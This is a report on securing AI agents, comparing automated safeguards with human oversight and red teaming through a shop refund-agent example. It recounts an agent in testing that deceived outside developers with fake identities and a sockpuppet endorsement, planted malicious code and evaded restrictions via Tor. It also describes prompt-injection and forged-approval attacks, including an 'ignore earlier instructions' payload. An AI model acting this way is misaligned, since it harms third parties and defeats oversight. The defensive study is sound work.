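# Human judgement as a complement to automated safeguards in generative AI security

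## How automated safeguards and people share the work

Generative AI systems produce text, images or code on request. When developers connect such a system to tools, which are functions that look up a record, send a message or move money, it becomes an agent. An agent takes actions, so its errors have effects outside the conversation. Organisations protect agents partly with automated safeguards, which are checks that act without a person. These include filters, fixed rules, monitors and classifiers (models that score an input, output or action as safe or unsafe). Organisations also rely on people to test the system, approve some of its actions, watch it at work and investigate when something goes wrong.

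Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) treats both automated safeguards and human approval as standard parts of an agent. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists human approvals alongside access controls, guardrails, logging and monitoring. Several layers are used because each has gaps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that no single control fully covers attacks arriving through an agent's tools, and describes a consensus for combining independent controls, including human approval for high-impact actions that are hard to reverse.

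### An agent that reads email and pays refunds

An online shop might use an agent to read customers' email, look up their orders and issue refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names refund approval as a suitable job for an agent, because the decisions depend on exceptions and context that a rulebook handles poorly. That dependence also makes the job attractive to cheats. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested five models in customer-service roles against people trying to extract money or favours, and found airline support the easiest to exploit. The most consistently effective technique was payload splitting, in which the attacker breaks a malicious request into several pieces.

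A customer emails to say that a kettle arrived broken. The email also contains hidden text, in white letters on a white background, instructing the AI agent to ignore its earlier instructions and send $1,000 to a bank account. This is prompt injection, the use of instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads to try to make it act against its user or owner.

Prompt injection works because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data. It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whether that text came from the shop or from the customer. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the attack with an older one in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent the older attack by keeping commands and data separate, but David C concludes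 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

Commercial products have had the same weakness. The security firm Capsule Security found that attackers could use public forms to extract company data from agents built on Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce, according to the OECD incident entry *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Microsoft and Salesforce both issued patches.

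A jailbreak is a related trick that instead targets the system's own safety policies. The user gets the system to break them, for instance by presenting a request for help forging receipts as part of a role-play. In practice the term overlaps with prompt injection, which OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, defines broadly enough to include a user simply asking a chatbot to drop its guardrails, according to the trade publication SC Media.

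### From the inbox to the bank

The kettle email first goes through an input filter. In OpenAI's illustration, a message much like the one hidden in the email is screened by length limits, blocklists, a moderation service that looks for abusive content, and two classifiers, one for relevance and one for safety. If the message fails, the customer gets a refusal; if it passes, the refund function runs. The diagram includes no person, but a company can add one at this stage. Stability Solutions, a firm in IMDA's collection of cases, has employees vet outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent receives them. The firm expects to drop the practice as the agent improves, and such vetting would hardly be practical for a shop that receives thousands of emails a day.

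The next safeguard is an injection detector, which looks specifically for text that tries to take over the agent. The detector in *LivePI* (2026) matches incoming text against six families of suspicious patterns, adds up the signals and returns a verdict of allow, review or block. A person could naturally handle the cases marked for review. Pattern matching is limited because an attacker can rephrase a forbidden sentence in endless ways, and David C warns against relying on it.

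A person who reviews the email at this stage may also miss the hidden instruction. The reviewer may see only a polite complaint about a kettle, while the model also receives the white text. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of New South Wales and Microsoft, distinguishes two obstacles. The review screen may omit the instruction, or it may display it in an encoding that the model can read but the reviewer can't.

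Suppose the email gets through and the customer has attached a spreadsheet as proof of purchase. The agent opens it in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps code from reaching the shop's other systems. People do their part of this step mostly in advance, when a developer decides what the sandbox may connect to.

The agent then proposes a refund. The most important checks at this point are access rights, which determine which tools the agent can call and with what values. David C relays a simple rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, this rules out the shop's design, because a stranger has no right to issue refunds, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't either. The shop can come fairly close to following the rule with ordinary code that caps each refund at the price paid and sends it only to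 the original card. The $1,000 transfer then fails, whatever effect the hidden text had on the model.

There is some evidence that restricting a model's calls from outside the model works well. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested two small open-weights models in 156 attack episodes per defence. One defence was an external monitor that allowed only calls authorised by the user's task. The models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the monitor allowed it in only 1.3% and 7.7%. With a protective instruction in the prompt instead, the rate at which the models obeyed the attacker fell from 67% to 65% for one and from 86% to 55% for the other. Marking untrusted text and adding a detector reduced the rates to 12% and 0%, though these attacks did not adapt to the defence, as a determined attacker would.

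Fixed rules miss some attacks. For example, a customer who falsely reports a broken $40 kettle may request a refund of a permitted amount to a permitted card. In simulations, Aljumaily and colleagues found that the attacks that got past their strictest monitor were similar. They were allowed actions with false or harmful content, such as a permitted email carrying a phishing link. They conclude that further checks on the values in a call can't eliminate these attacks.

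An action classifier is an option between fixed rules and human approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for its coding agent, Claude Code. Before a risky command runs, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, because they could contain a prompt injection. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and escalates to a person. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority, expertise or information.

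In the shop, a support employee can also approve the refund directly. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* describes how the software records a pending approval instead of running the function, and saves the state of the job. Once someone approves or rejects the action, the job resumes from the same point, even hours later. The page also warns that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain. If the shop's email agent hands over to a separate refund agent, the check belongs next to the refund function.

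Last, an output filter scans the agent's reply for personal data, and a log monitor searches message and tool call records for unusual patterns. David C points out that failed calls deserve attention because attackers usually need several tries. A burst of rejected refunds may be the first sign of an attack that hasn't yet worked, and someone has to be available to read the alert.

### Counting the errors

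A false alarm is a harmless item, such as an honest refund request, that a check stops or flags. A missed attack is a harmful item that gets through. The catch rate is the share of harmful items that a check stops, so a check that misses 17% of them has a catch rate of 83%.

Safeguards that block fewer harmless actions tend to miss more harmful ones. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages, and the fast first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flagged, cut that to 0.4%. But the share of harmful actions the classifier missed rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

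If the shop received 10,000 refund requests in a month and 20 were fraudulent, then at these rates the full classifier would stop about 17 of the 20 and block about 40 honest customers. The fast stage alone would miss only about one fraudulent request but would block nearly 850 honest customers. These estimates call for some caution because the rates come from coding and the 52 cases weren't attacks by outsiders.

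An employee who reviews the requests the full classifier blocked therefore spends most of the time on honest customers and never sees the three frauds that passed. Clearing honest customers is useful, but to catch more fraud, someone has to review the requests the classifier allowed. The harmful requests this reviewer stops are the reviewer's added catches.

### Before, during or after

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes oversight of the running system as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before a decision takes effect. It adds that merely including a person is unlikely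 to prevent harmful outcomes. The effect depends largely on the person's place in the process.

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action before an agent takes it. Before issuing a refund, for example, a shop's agent sends a permission prompt, which is a request to approve or refuse one action, and waits for an answer. The shop needn't require approval for every refund. IMDA describes arrangements ranging from approval of every action, to approval of significant steps, to approval of only critical ones, such as payments above a set amount.

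A human on the loop watches a system and can interrupt it. For example, an agent issues refunds by default while an employee monitors its activity on a screen and can press a button to pause it. Customers wait less, but this works only if a refund takes longer to complete than the employee takes to notice a problem.

A person who reviews afterwards reads the log the next morning, which may be soon enough if the shop can still recall the money. If the money has left a stranger's account, the review can only prevent the next loss.

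*Human oversight of AI systems*, from the legal site In Principle, explains that EU ethics guidelines use the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" and add a "human in command", who supervises the system at a high level. In a shop that uses an AI agent, this would be the manager who decides whether the agent should handle refunds at all.

Having a person approve actions beforehand is weak as the only barrier. Suppose an employee refuses nine in ten bad requests and a hijacked agent keeps asking. After 25 requests, the chance that at least one has been approved is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. This assumes independent decisions, and a real employee would probably grow suspicious well before the twenty-fifth. Still, Aljumaily and colleagues got a similar result in a simulation where no fixed rules screened requests before they reached the reviewer. A fully compromised model achieved a severe action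 in 92.6% of runs, even with a reviewer who never tired. They propose a limit on requests, after which the software refuses automatically.

### Who sees what

A developer builds or changes a system that uses generative AI, and an operator runs, supervises or reviews it once it is in use. Several of the people involved with the refund agent are operators by this definition, but they see different evidence because their jobs differ.

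| Person | Job at the shop | What they typically see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Writes the agent's instructions, sets its access rights and installs the checks | Code, settings and test results, but few live emails |
| Operator on duty | Keeps the agent running and can pause it | Activity screens, alerts and queues |
| User who approves | Answers permission prompts; here, a support employee | One proposed refund and whatever context the prompt includes |
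| Abuse reviewer | Examines flagged messages and accounts | Patterns across customers, such as many claims with the same photograph |
| Red teamer | Attacks the shop's own system to find weaknesses before others do | The agent's responses to deliberate tricks |
| Incident responder | Contains an attack and repairs the damage | Logs and payment records, usually after the first loss |

Organisations divide these duties differently. In IMDA's illustration, product teams build, test and monitor the agent, while security teams set baseline guardrails, respond to incidents and carry out red teaming and threat modelling. A threat model is the list of attackers, attacks and harms that a safeguard or test was built to cover. If the shop's list includes hidden text but not faked photographs, the shop may get good test results and still pay refunds on faked photographs.

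Each of these people makes the shop safer only if they know something missing from the safeguard's inputs and rules, and use it before the money leaves. The support employee, for example, might notice that the kettle in the photograph is a model the shop has never sold. But people may not use what they know if they approve requests out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that review can become habitual. Most of the prompts were probably for routine commands, as Anthropic also notes, so the approval rate alone can't show how many harmful ones went through.

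## What people know that an automated safeguard does not

When the shop's agent pays a refund it should have refused, the fix depends on the cause. The safeguard may have lacked a fact it needed, or it may have had all the facts and still produced the wrong result. The threat model may also have left out this harm, so no check covered it.

A customer might write that the shop's manager agreed by phone to refund a $340 espresso machine two weeks after the return deadline. The classifier receives the email and the order record, neither of which shows whether the call took place, but the manager knows whether it did. Staff often know what a colleague meant by an instruction, who normally makes a certain request, and what the business permits. The support employee may know that one café always orders through the same clerk, so a refund request from anyone else there looks odd. The shop may also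 have an unwritten rule that customers can keep broken items that cost less than the return postage.

Suppose a customer complains on 12 May that a kettle arrived broken, but the courier's record shows delivery on 14 May. A classifier that receives both dates and passes the request has misjudged it. A second reader might catch the contradiction, but so might a better model with the same two documents. As a rough test, no fact was missing if a careful reader with exactly the safeguard's inputs would have got the answer right.

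A threat model might miss a burglar who sends refund requests only to learn from the agent's replies which addresses are due to receive expensive parcels. The shop's checks only cover money going out, so they would pass every message. Finding attacks like this is a job for red teamers.

A more capable model will probably make fewer misjudgements, but it can't supply a fact that nobody has given it. People may therefore always be able to contribute by providing missing facts.

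### Emails that claim someone's approval

A false claim of approval is a simple way to deceive a safeguard that can't check the facts. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) generated 4,200 pairs of business emails addressed to people who use an AI email assistant. The emails in each pair differ by a single clause. In a pair about a supplier contract, one email claims that company policy has already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other says only that an automatic reply would be fine. Neither uses typical prompt injection wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.

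The researchers scored all 8,400 emails with two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting prompt injection, and measured how well the scores separated the emails claiming authority from the neutral ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen email claiming authority scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The older version's AUROC was 0.43 and the newer one's was 0.59.

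This result supports only a limited conclusion. A person could sort most of these emails into two groups without knowing anything about the company, because only one group contains claims of authorisation. Prompt Guard probably failed because Meta trained it to detect something else. Neither a classifier nor a person can tell from the email alone whether the authorisation exists.

An obvious improvement is to show the checker what the user asked for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this indirectly by giving the emails to agents that had the user's instructions. When the user had asked for replies, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B sent one over 97% of the time. When the user had asked only for something like a summary, it still wrongly replied to 54% of the emails claiming authority and 50% of the neutral ones. The instructions therefore affected its behaviour far more than the false claim did. A version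 with extra training to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88% and 85% respectively.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, wrongly replied in only 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had a second model write the attack emails, with access to the agent's standing instructions and feedback after each failure. Given three series of up to 15 attempts at each of 150 scenarios, the second model succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. Its most common trick was to quote a forged message from the user earlier in the email thread. The agent had recognised the original claim of authorisation as an outsider's assertion, but it treated the forged quotation as the user's own words. The same emails also worked on other companies' models, succeeding 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro.

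*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested checkers more directly. Two small general-purpose models were given the user's request and text returned by one of the agent's tools, then asked whether the text was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, these models caught between 54% and 78% of injections on two agent benchmarks. The best dedicated detector, which was not given the request, caught 82% on one benchmark and 100% on the other. Adding the request to the input of a small classifier called Sheltron lowered its catch rate on the first benchmark from 20% to 9%, though its makers had never documented that use.

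Liu's injections were instructions planted in data, which a detector can often recognise without knowing what the user wanted, so they provide little evidence of how a strong checker would handle a false claim of approval. Together, the two studies suggest that a good model with the user's instructions would probably stop the plain version of the claim but would often fail against a forger who can make text appear to come from the user. A developer could tell the checker to disregard anything in an email that is presented as coming from the user or the manager, but this would block genuine requests from customers whom the manager had phoned as well as forged ones.

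Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that this trade-off doesn't depend on how good the model is. If a genuine request and a forged one leave the agent with exactly the same evidence, it must approve both with the same probability, *p*. It refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p* and pays the forged one with probability *p*, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. If the shop approves 90% of such requests, it turns away 10% of the honest customers and pays 90% of the forgers. They don't prove that such pairs will always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify.

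The proof applies to people as well as machines. The same arithmetic holds for a support employee who reads the same email and clicks "approve", unless the employee already knows something else about the case or finds out more, for example by calling the manager.

### Whether people are indispensable

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that agents can't be secure without human participation, at least with current models. They reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026. They see the central problem as judging whether an agent's action matches what its user wants, and they give five reasons why automated checks can't do this alone.

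They argue first that prompts are imprecise. An automated check on intent compares the agent's actions with the user's request, but a request such as "fix this bug" leaves open which files the agent may change. A user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions unintentionally authorises any instructions an attacker has put there. A request to "deal with the refund emails" is similarly imprecise, and could also authorise instructions an attacker has put in an email.

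People can write better instructions before the agent starts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 scenarios in which the same email thread contained an authorised request and an unauthorised one to write to an outsider. When the user had described only what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external messages needed the user's sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

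Examples of normal requests also helped, though less consistently across models. In a separate test, a history of legitimate requests cut the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out requests beyond its remit from 30% to 7%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell only from 32% to 24%. Wang and colleagues are right that people are needed somewhere, because a person still has to set the boundary, but a sentence written in advance can do much of what that person would otherwise have to do.

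The second premise is that some ambiguity is irreducible. The right action can depend on who is asking and why, and if the prompt leaves this out, even a perfect model can't infer it. Wang and colleagues cite a software engineering experiment in which agents that could ask for clarification improved their task success by up to 74%. This premise is the strongest of the five because better models don't weaken it. However, a fact missing from the prompt may be available elsewhere.

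| What the safeguard lacks | Where the fact is | How the shop could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| How many refunds this customer has claimed | Order database | Look it up before each decision |
| Which clerk normally writes for the café | Past emails | Give the classifier the correspondence |
| Whether customers may keep cheap broken items | Staff habit | Write the rule down |
| Whether the manager promised a refund by phone | The manager's memory | Record the call, or ask the manager |
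| Whether to forgive a loyal customer's late return | Nowhere yet | Have someone decide |

Supplying facts also has risks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker who shapes an agent's early correspondence can influence what it later treats as normal. For example, a fraudster might pose as the café's new clerk and send a few harmless emails before asking for money. The shop also can't look up whether to forgive the late return, because nobody has decided. That is a judgement call, a decision that no written rule settles because facts are missing or the standard is open to dispute.

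Wang and colleagues also object to using one model to guard another. An attacker who can fool the agent with a prompt injection may be able to fool the judge in the same way. They also cite evidence that models fine-tuned as judges lose accuracy on material unlike their training data. They consider the problem structural, so they don't expect more capable models to remove it.

Developers can partly protect an automated judge from manipulation by keeping the attacker's text away from it, as Anthropic does by withholding files and web pages from Claude Code's action classifier. But the judge then also misses any true facts in that text, such as a customer's statement in an email that the kettle was broken. People can be manipulated too, so the risk of manipulation is a reason to prefer human judgement only if people are harder to fool. Wang and colleagues report no measurements of that.

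The fourth premise is that people express their intent more reliably than a model can infer it. If a user allows an agent to read files only in one project folder, ordinary code can enforce that rule every time. A model that has to decide whether reading a system's password file is relevant to fixing a web app must guess what the user never stated.

The example is favourable because a simple rule settles it. The shop's cap on refunds is just as reliable, but it can't tell whether a kettle is broken. Some products in Wang and colleagues' own survey also put users' rules in the agent's prompt and rely on the model to comply, instead of enforcing them with code. The survey describes how "always allow" buttons widen an agent's permissions with each click, while users rarely narrow them again. Such a click may authorise far more than the user intended. Inference has had some success. Wang and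 colleagues cite a system that predicted users' permission decisions from context with 85% accuracy, though the decision a user would make isn't necessarily safe.

The last premise is based on industry practice. Of the 21 products, 16 let people limit what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval while the agent runs, and 14 let people write policies. None automatically checks the agent's actions against the user's request, a technique that Wang and colleagues call intent anchoring. They describe this pattern as a natural experiment in which companies independently discovered that human participation is more reliable.

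The count of zero is out of date. Claude Code was among the 21 products, and Anthropic has since made its action classifier the default. The classifier judges commands against what the user asked for. Even a correct count would be weak evidence, because the survey recorded which features companies had documented publicly and didn't compare how many attacks each feature stopped. Companies may also choose permission prompts because they are easy to build.

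Wang and colleagues also apply this reasoning inconsistently. They found no product using risk-adaptive approval, in which the software estimates the risk of each action and requests a person's approval only for the dangerous ones. They treat this lack of adoption as a research opportunity, citing an experiment in which the method stopped every targeted attack with a 2% loss in usefulness. By the same standard, zero adoption shouldn't count for much against intent anchoring.

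Because prompts are imprecise and some ambiguity can't be removed, someone has to say what the user or the business wants, and sometimes the only way to find out is to ask. Wang and colleagues go further and want people to remain the final authority on intent. That may be wise, but the claim needs evidence that people decide well when asked, which a survey of product features can't provide.

### An AI agent's attack on a software project

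In July 2026, people outside any formal oversight arrangement stopped an attack by an AI agent that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and disabled the developers' anti-hacking classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

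In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were connected to one effort by a Mythos 5 agent, in a run that, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, lasted over 30 hours. The agent couldn't find a way into the simulated network, so it searched the code-sharing site GitHub for names from the exercise and found an unrelated project that matched a keyword. A developer's email address also matched a term in the simulated network's records. Because of these coincidences, the agent treated real people as part of the exercise.

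The agent then submitted a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, that looked like a fix for a crash but contained malicious code. It also wrote to developers under invented identities and planted hidden instructions for their AI coding tools.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted malicious code from an AI agent and warned the project's maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent altered the code, claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing, and kept pressing the maintainer to accept the change. It also endorsed the change from a second account it had created, claiming to have reviewed the code independently. According to a summary of the model's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison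 (2026), the agent planned to post this endorsement a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the two wouldn't look coordinated.

Demir didn't realise that he was arguing with an AI agent, and the replies made him doubt his own conclusion. He settled the matter by running the code in a sandbox and using Claude to help evaluate it. The maintainer refused the change and closed the request.

AISI also describes a member of the public, apparently Demir, who opened suspect code in an isolated environment. The isolation mattered because, according to Chaos Labs, the agent briefly gained full control inside that environment and looked for GitHub credentials, though it recovered nothing.

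The manipulation therefore misled Demir for a while, as it might have misled a judge model. He corrected his mistake by getting new evidence, which is also the only way to escape Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's trade-off. An automated checker with its own sandbox might have run the same test. Because AISI had disabled the models' usual safeguards, the incident can't show how much people would have added to working safeguards.

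Only people knew some of the facts that could have prevented the attack. The developers knew their projects had nothing to do with a test. AISI's staff knew they didn't want agents deceiving strangers, but they hadn't told the agents. According to Chaos Labs, the prompt specified which networks were in scope but didn't explain how the agents could use the public internet. In several runs, a configuration error also marked the intended entry point as out of scope.

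Missing facts are only part of the explanation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the evaluation in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Telling the agent that the developers were real might therefore not have stopped it. The researchers warn that invalid justifications could also make monitoring more difficult. For example, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning might accept them.

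The maintainer's refusal kept the malicious code out of the project, but AISI learned of the episode from an automated alert. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then used automated scanning and manual analysis to examine all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages by Chaos Labs' count. They found that agents in separate runs had shared a GitHub account and used it to leave one another messages.

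The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the lack of monitoring the common failure in this and several similar incidents.

AISI found no evidence that real-world harm resulted, and it credits human judgement and standard good practice with stopping the worst outcomes. But it warns that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on human vigilance, because no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. AISI plans changes including finer control of internet access and real-time monitoring that can block an action before it reaches anyone outside.

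## Finding attacks that are not yet on anyone's list

The most serious attack in AISI's evaluation was one AISI hadn't set out to test. Red teaming is meant to find such attacks before a system goes into use. Programs now do much of this work, and several studies have compared their performance with people's.

That question mixes two activities. One is searching a fixed threat model, which means looking for inputs that cause the attacks and harms already on the list. The other is adding new entries to the list. Suppose the shop's list includes hidden text that makes the agent send money. Searching means trying thousands of wordings and hiding places for that text. Adding an entry means thinking of a different attack, such as the burglar who uses the agent's replies to locate expensive parcels.

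In these studies, programs find more weaknesses than human testers on standard benchmarks, and at lower cost, so some readers conclude that human testers are becoming dispensable. Gaikwad (2026) objects in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that a benchmark measures only the search for known kinds of harm. Gaikwad proposes separately measuring how fast testers bring up kinds that nobody had catalogued.

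### How an automated attacker works

Most automated attackers repeat a cycle of generating attacks, scoring them and revising the best ones. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues built one that plants text in the data an agent reads. A language model proposes eight pieces of text at a time. The program plants each one, runs the agent and records its actions, and a second model scores the result from 1 to 10. The program then gives the first model a selection of past attempts with their scores and prompts it for better ones. A yes-or-no score would work poorly because it wouldn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

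GPT-Red, an attacker from OpenAI, also improves through training. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained it against several defending models that were learning at the same time. Before each round, OpenAI's software picks a task for the defender, a place where the attacker may write, and a goal for the attack, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red tests draft attacks on the defender, then submits one. It earns a reward if the attack achieves the goal, and nothing if the attack changes something a real attacker couldn't reach.

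An attacker like this keeps only the attempts that raise its score. Suppose the shop's program earns points when the agent sends money to the wrong account. If an attempt instead makes the agent reveal a stranger's delivery address, it exposes a real weakness, but the program discards it because it earns no points unless money moves.

A poor scoring rule can also reward attacks that don't demonstrate a real weakness. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the score rose as the target model became more likely to print a certain phrase. The attacker learned to raise the score by repeating the phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The researchers therefore checked by hand that their reported attacks weren't exploiting the scoring.

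Newer automated attackers rely less on people to design their methods. In Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri's *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites the attack strategy itself, which raised the average success rate by 17 percentage points over the strongest earlier method. A fixed program still scores the results, so the agent finds better ways to reach the same goals.

Those goals often come from older lists. *X-AgentRed* (2026), an automated attacker for personal assistants, takes its categories of harm from three earlier research projects and OWASP's list of threats to agents. The interview study *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that some people who build new testing methods reused existing collections of harmful prompts and so adopted those collections' definitions of harm. A few also found labelling errors. Choosing categories in advance makes testing more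 systematic, but it may cause testers to miss harms that nobody expected.

The wording of red-teaming instructions also affects how often attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then varied the instructions for one automated attacker and kept the rest of the set-up the same. They rewrote five real sets of instructions to name three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Naming a different kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching the target model (1.31). Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't, although other features of those instructions may explain part of the gap.

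Feffer and colleagues conclude that whoever writes the instructions largely decides which risks an exercise covers. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured how often attacks succeeded, not how often an attacker came across a harm that its instructions had left out.

### Contests between people and programs

The security firm Dreadnode runs Crucible, a website with puzzles about attacking language models. In a typical puzzle, the user has to make a chatbot reveal a secret it has been instructed to protect. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. They classified each session as manual or automated using the number and timing of requests and labels from two language models. Users who automated at least part of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared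 with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

This gap probably overstates what automation contributes. The manual group includes people who typed a few messages and left, and 41% of all users never solved anything. Someone who writes a script knows how to program and has usually decided to persist. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automated execution, but their figures don't clearly support this. Users who mixed the two methods on a puzzle solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated, though the mixed group may have faced harder puzzles.

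Manual work had a clearly higher success rate on four puzzles. The table's last column is an estimate based on the study's rounded percentages.

| Puzzle | Task | Solved by hand | Solved with automation | Users who automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extractor | Get a chatbot to give up protected information | 33% | 27% | About 15 |
| librarian | Reach protected records through a chatbot connected to a database | 41% | 25% | About 4 |
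| squeeze2 | Get a whole secret out despite a limit on answer length | 57% | 50% | About 6 |
| squeeze3 | Another puzzle of the same kind | 9% | 0% | About 2 |

With so few automated users, these differences could easily be chance. Mulla and colleagues also argue that people are better at creative puzzles and programs at systematic exploration. In their examples, one person obtained a secret in 12 messages by disguising the request as a riddle, and one script succeeded on its 614th variation of a database request. But on the puzzles that called for systematic exploration, successful manual users were faster by a median of 13 minutes, which partly contradicts the pattern. Speed is a doubtful measure here, though, because people have little reason to write a script for a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes.

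Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. They also held a contest with over 500 participants and compared the results with those of an automated search on 29 shared scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

That result compares a crowd with a single run of one program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Nasr and colleagues give other reasons the comparison is difficult. Contestants range from beginners to experts, so their average is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do. Counting attempts is also misleading, because people write prompts slowly and a program can make many more. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, and the program's search would probably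 have done better if it had been restarted several times.

Another prompt injection contest shows how unevenly skill is spread. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. An attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. In all, 8,648 attacks succeeded, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company that hires a few average testers could miss an attack like that.

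Wallace and colleagues later tried GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from this contest. As an attacker, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants without special training and with only one try, and GPT-Red did much better. People are therefore no longer the more successful attackers on fixed scenarios like these, although Nasr and colleagues had concluded in October 2025 that they often were. Human attacks also go out of date. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red's attacks, resisted all the contestants' saved attacks that Wallace and colleagues replayed.

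In all these comparisons, the organisers chose the goal, and in the prompt injection contests they also chose where the attacker could write. The results therefore show how well people and programs search within those limits. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed.

### Red teaming at Microsoft

Microsoft's AI red team has more freedom to decide what to look for. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues describe over 80 operations up to October 2024. The team starts with the damage a product could do in use and works backwards to the attacks that could cause it. A model that summarises patient records can do more damage than the same model helping someone write fiction, so the two products need different tests.

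Several of their findings involved the system around the model. In one operation, the team prompted the system in a less widely used language to discover the names of internal functions, planted instructions that made it write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. In another, an outdated video-processing component let a specially made file reach internal resources, a flaw that testers would have missed if they had only sent prompts to the language model.

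The team also defines new kinds of harm when a model gains new abilities. When models became more persuasive, the team asked whether a scammer could automate phone fraud. To find out, the testers used prompts to get a model to adopt the scammer's goal and connected it to speech-recognition and text-to-speech software. Existing benchmarks couldn't have measured this risk, because they only cover harms that someone has already defined.

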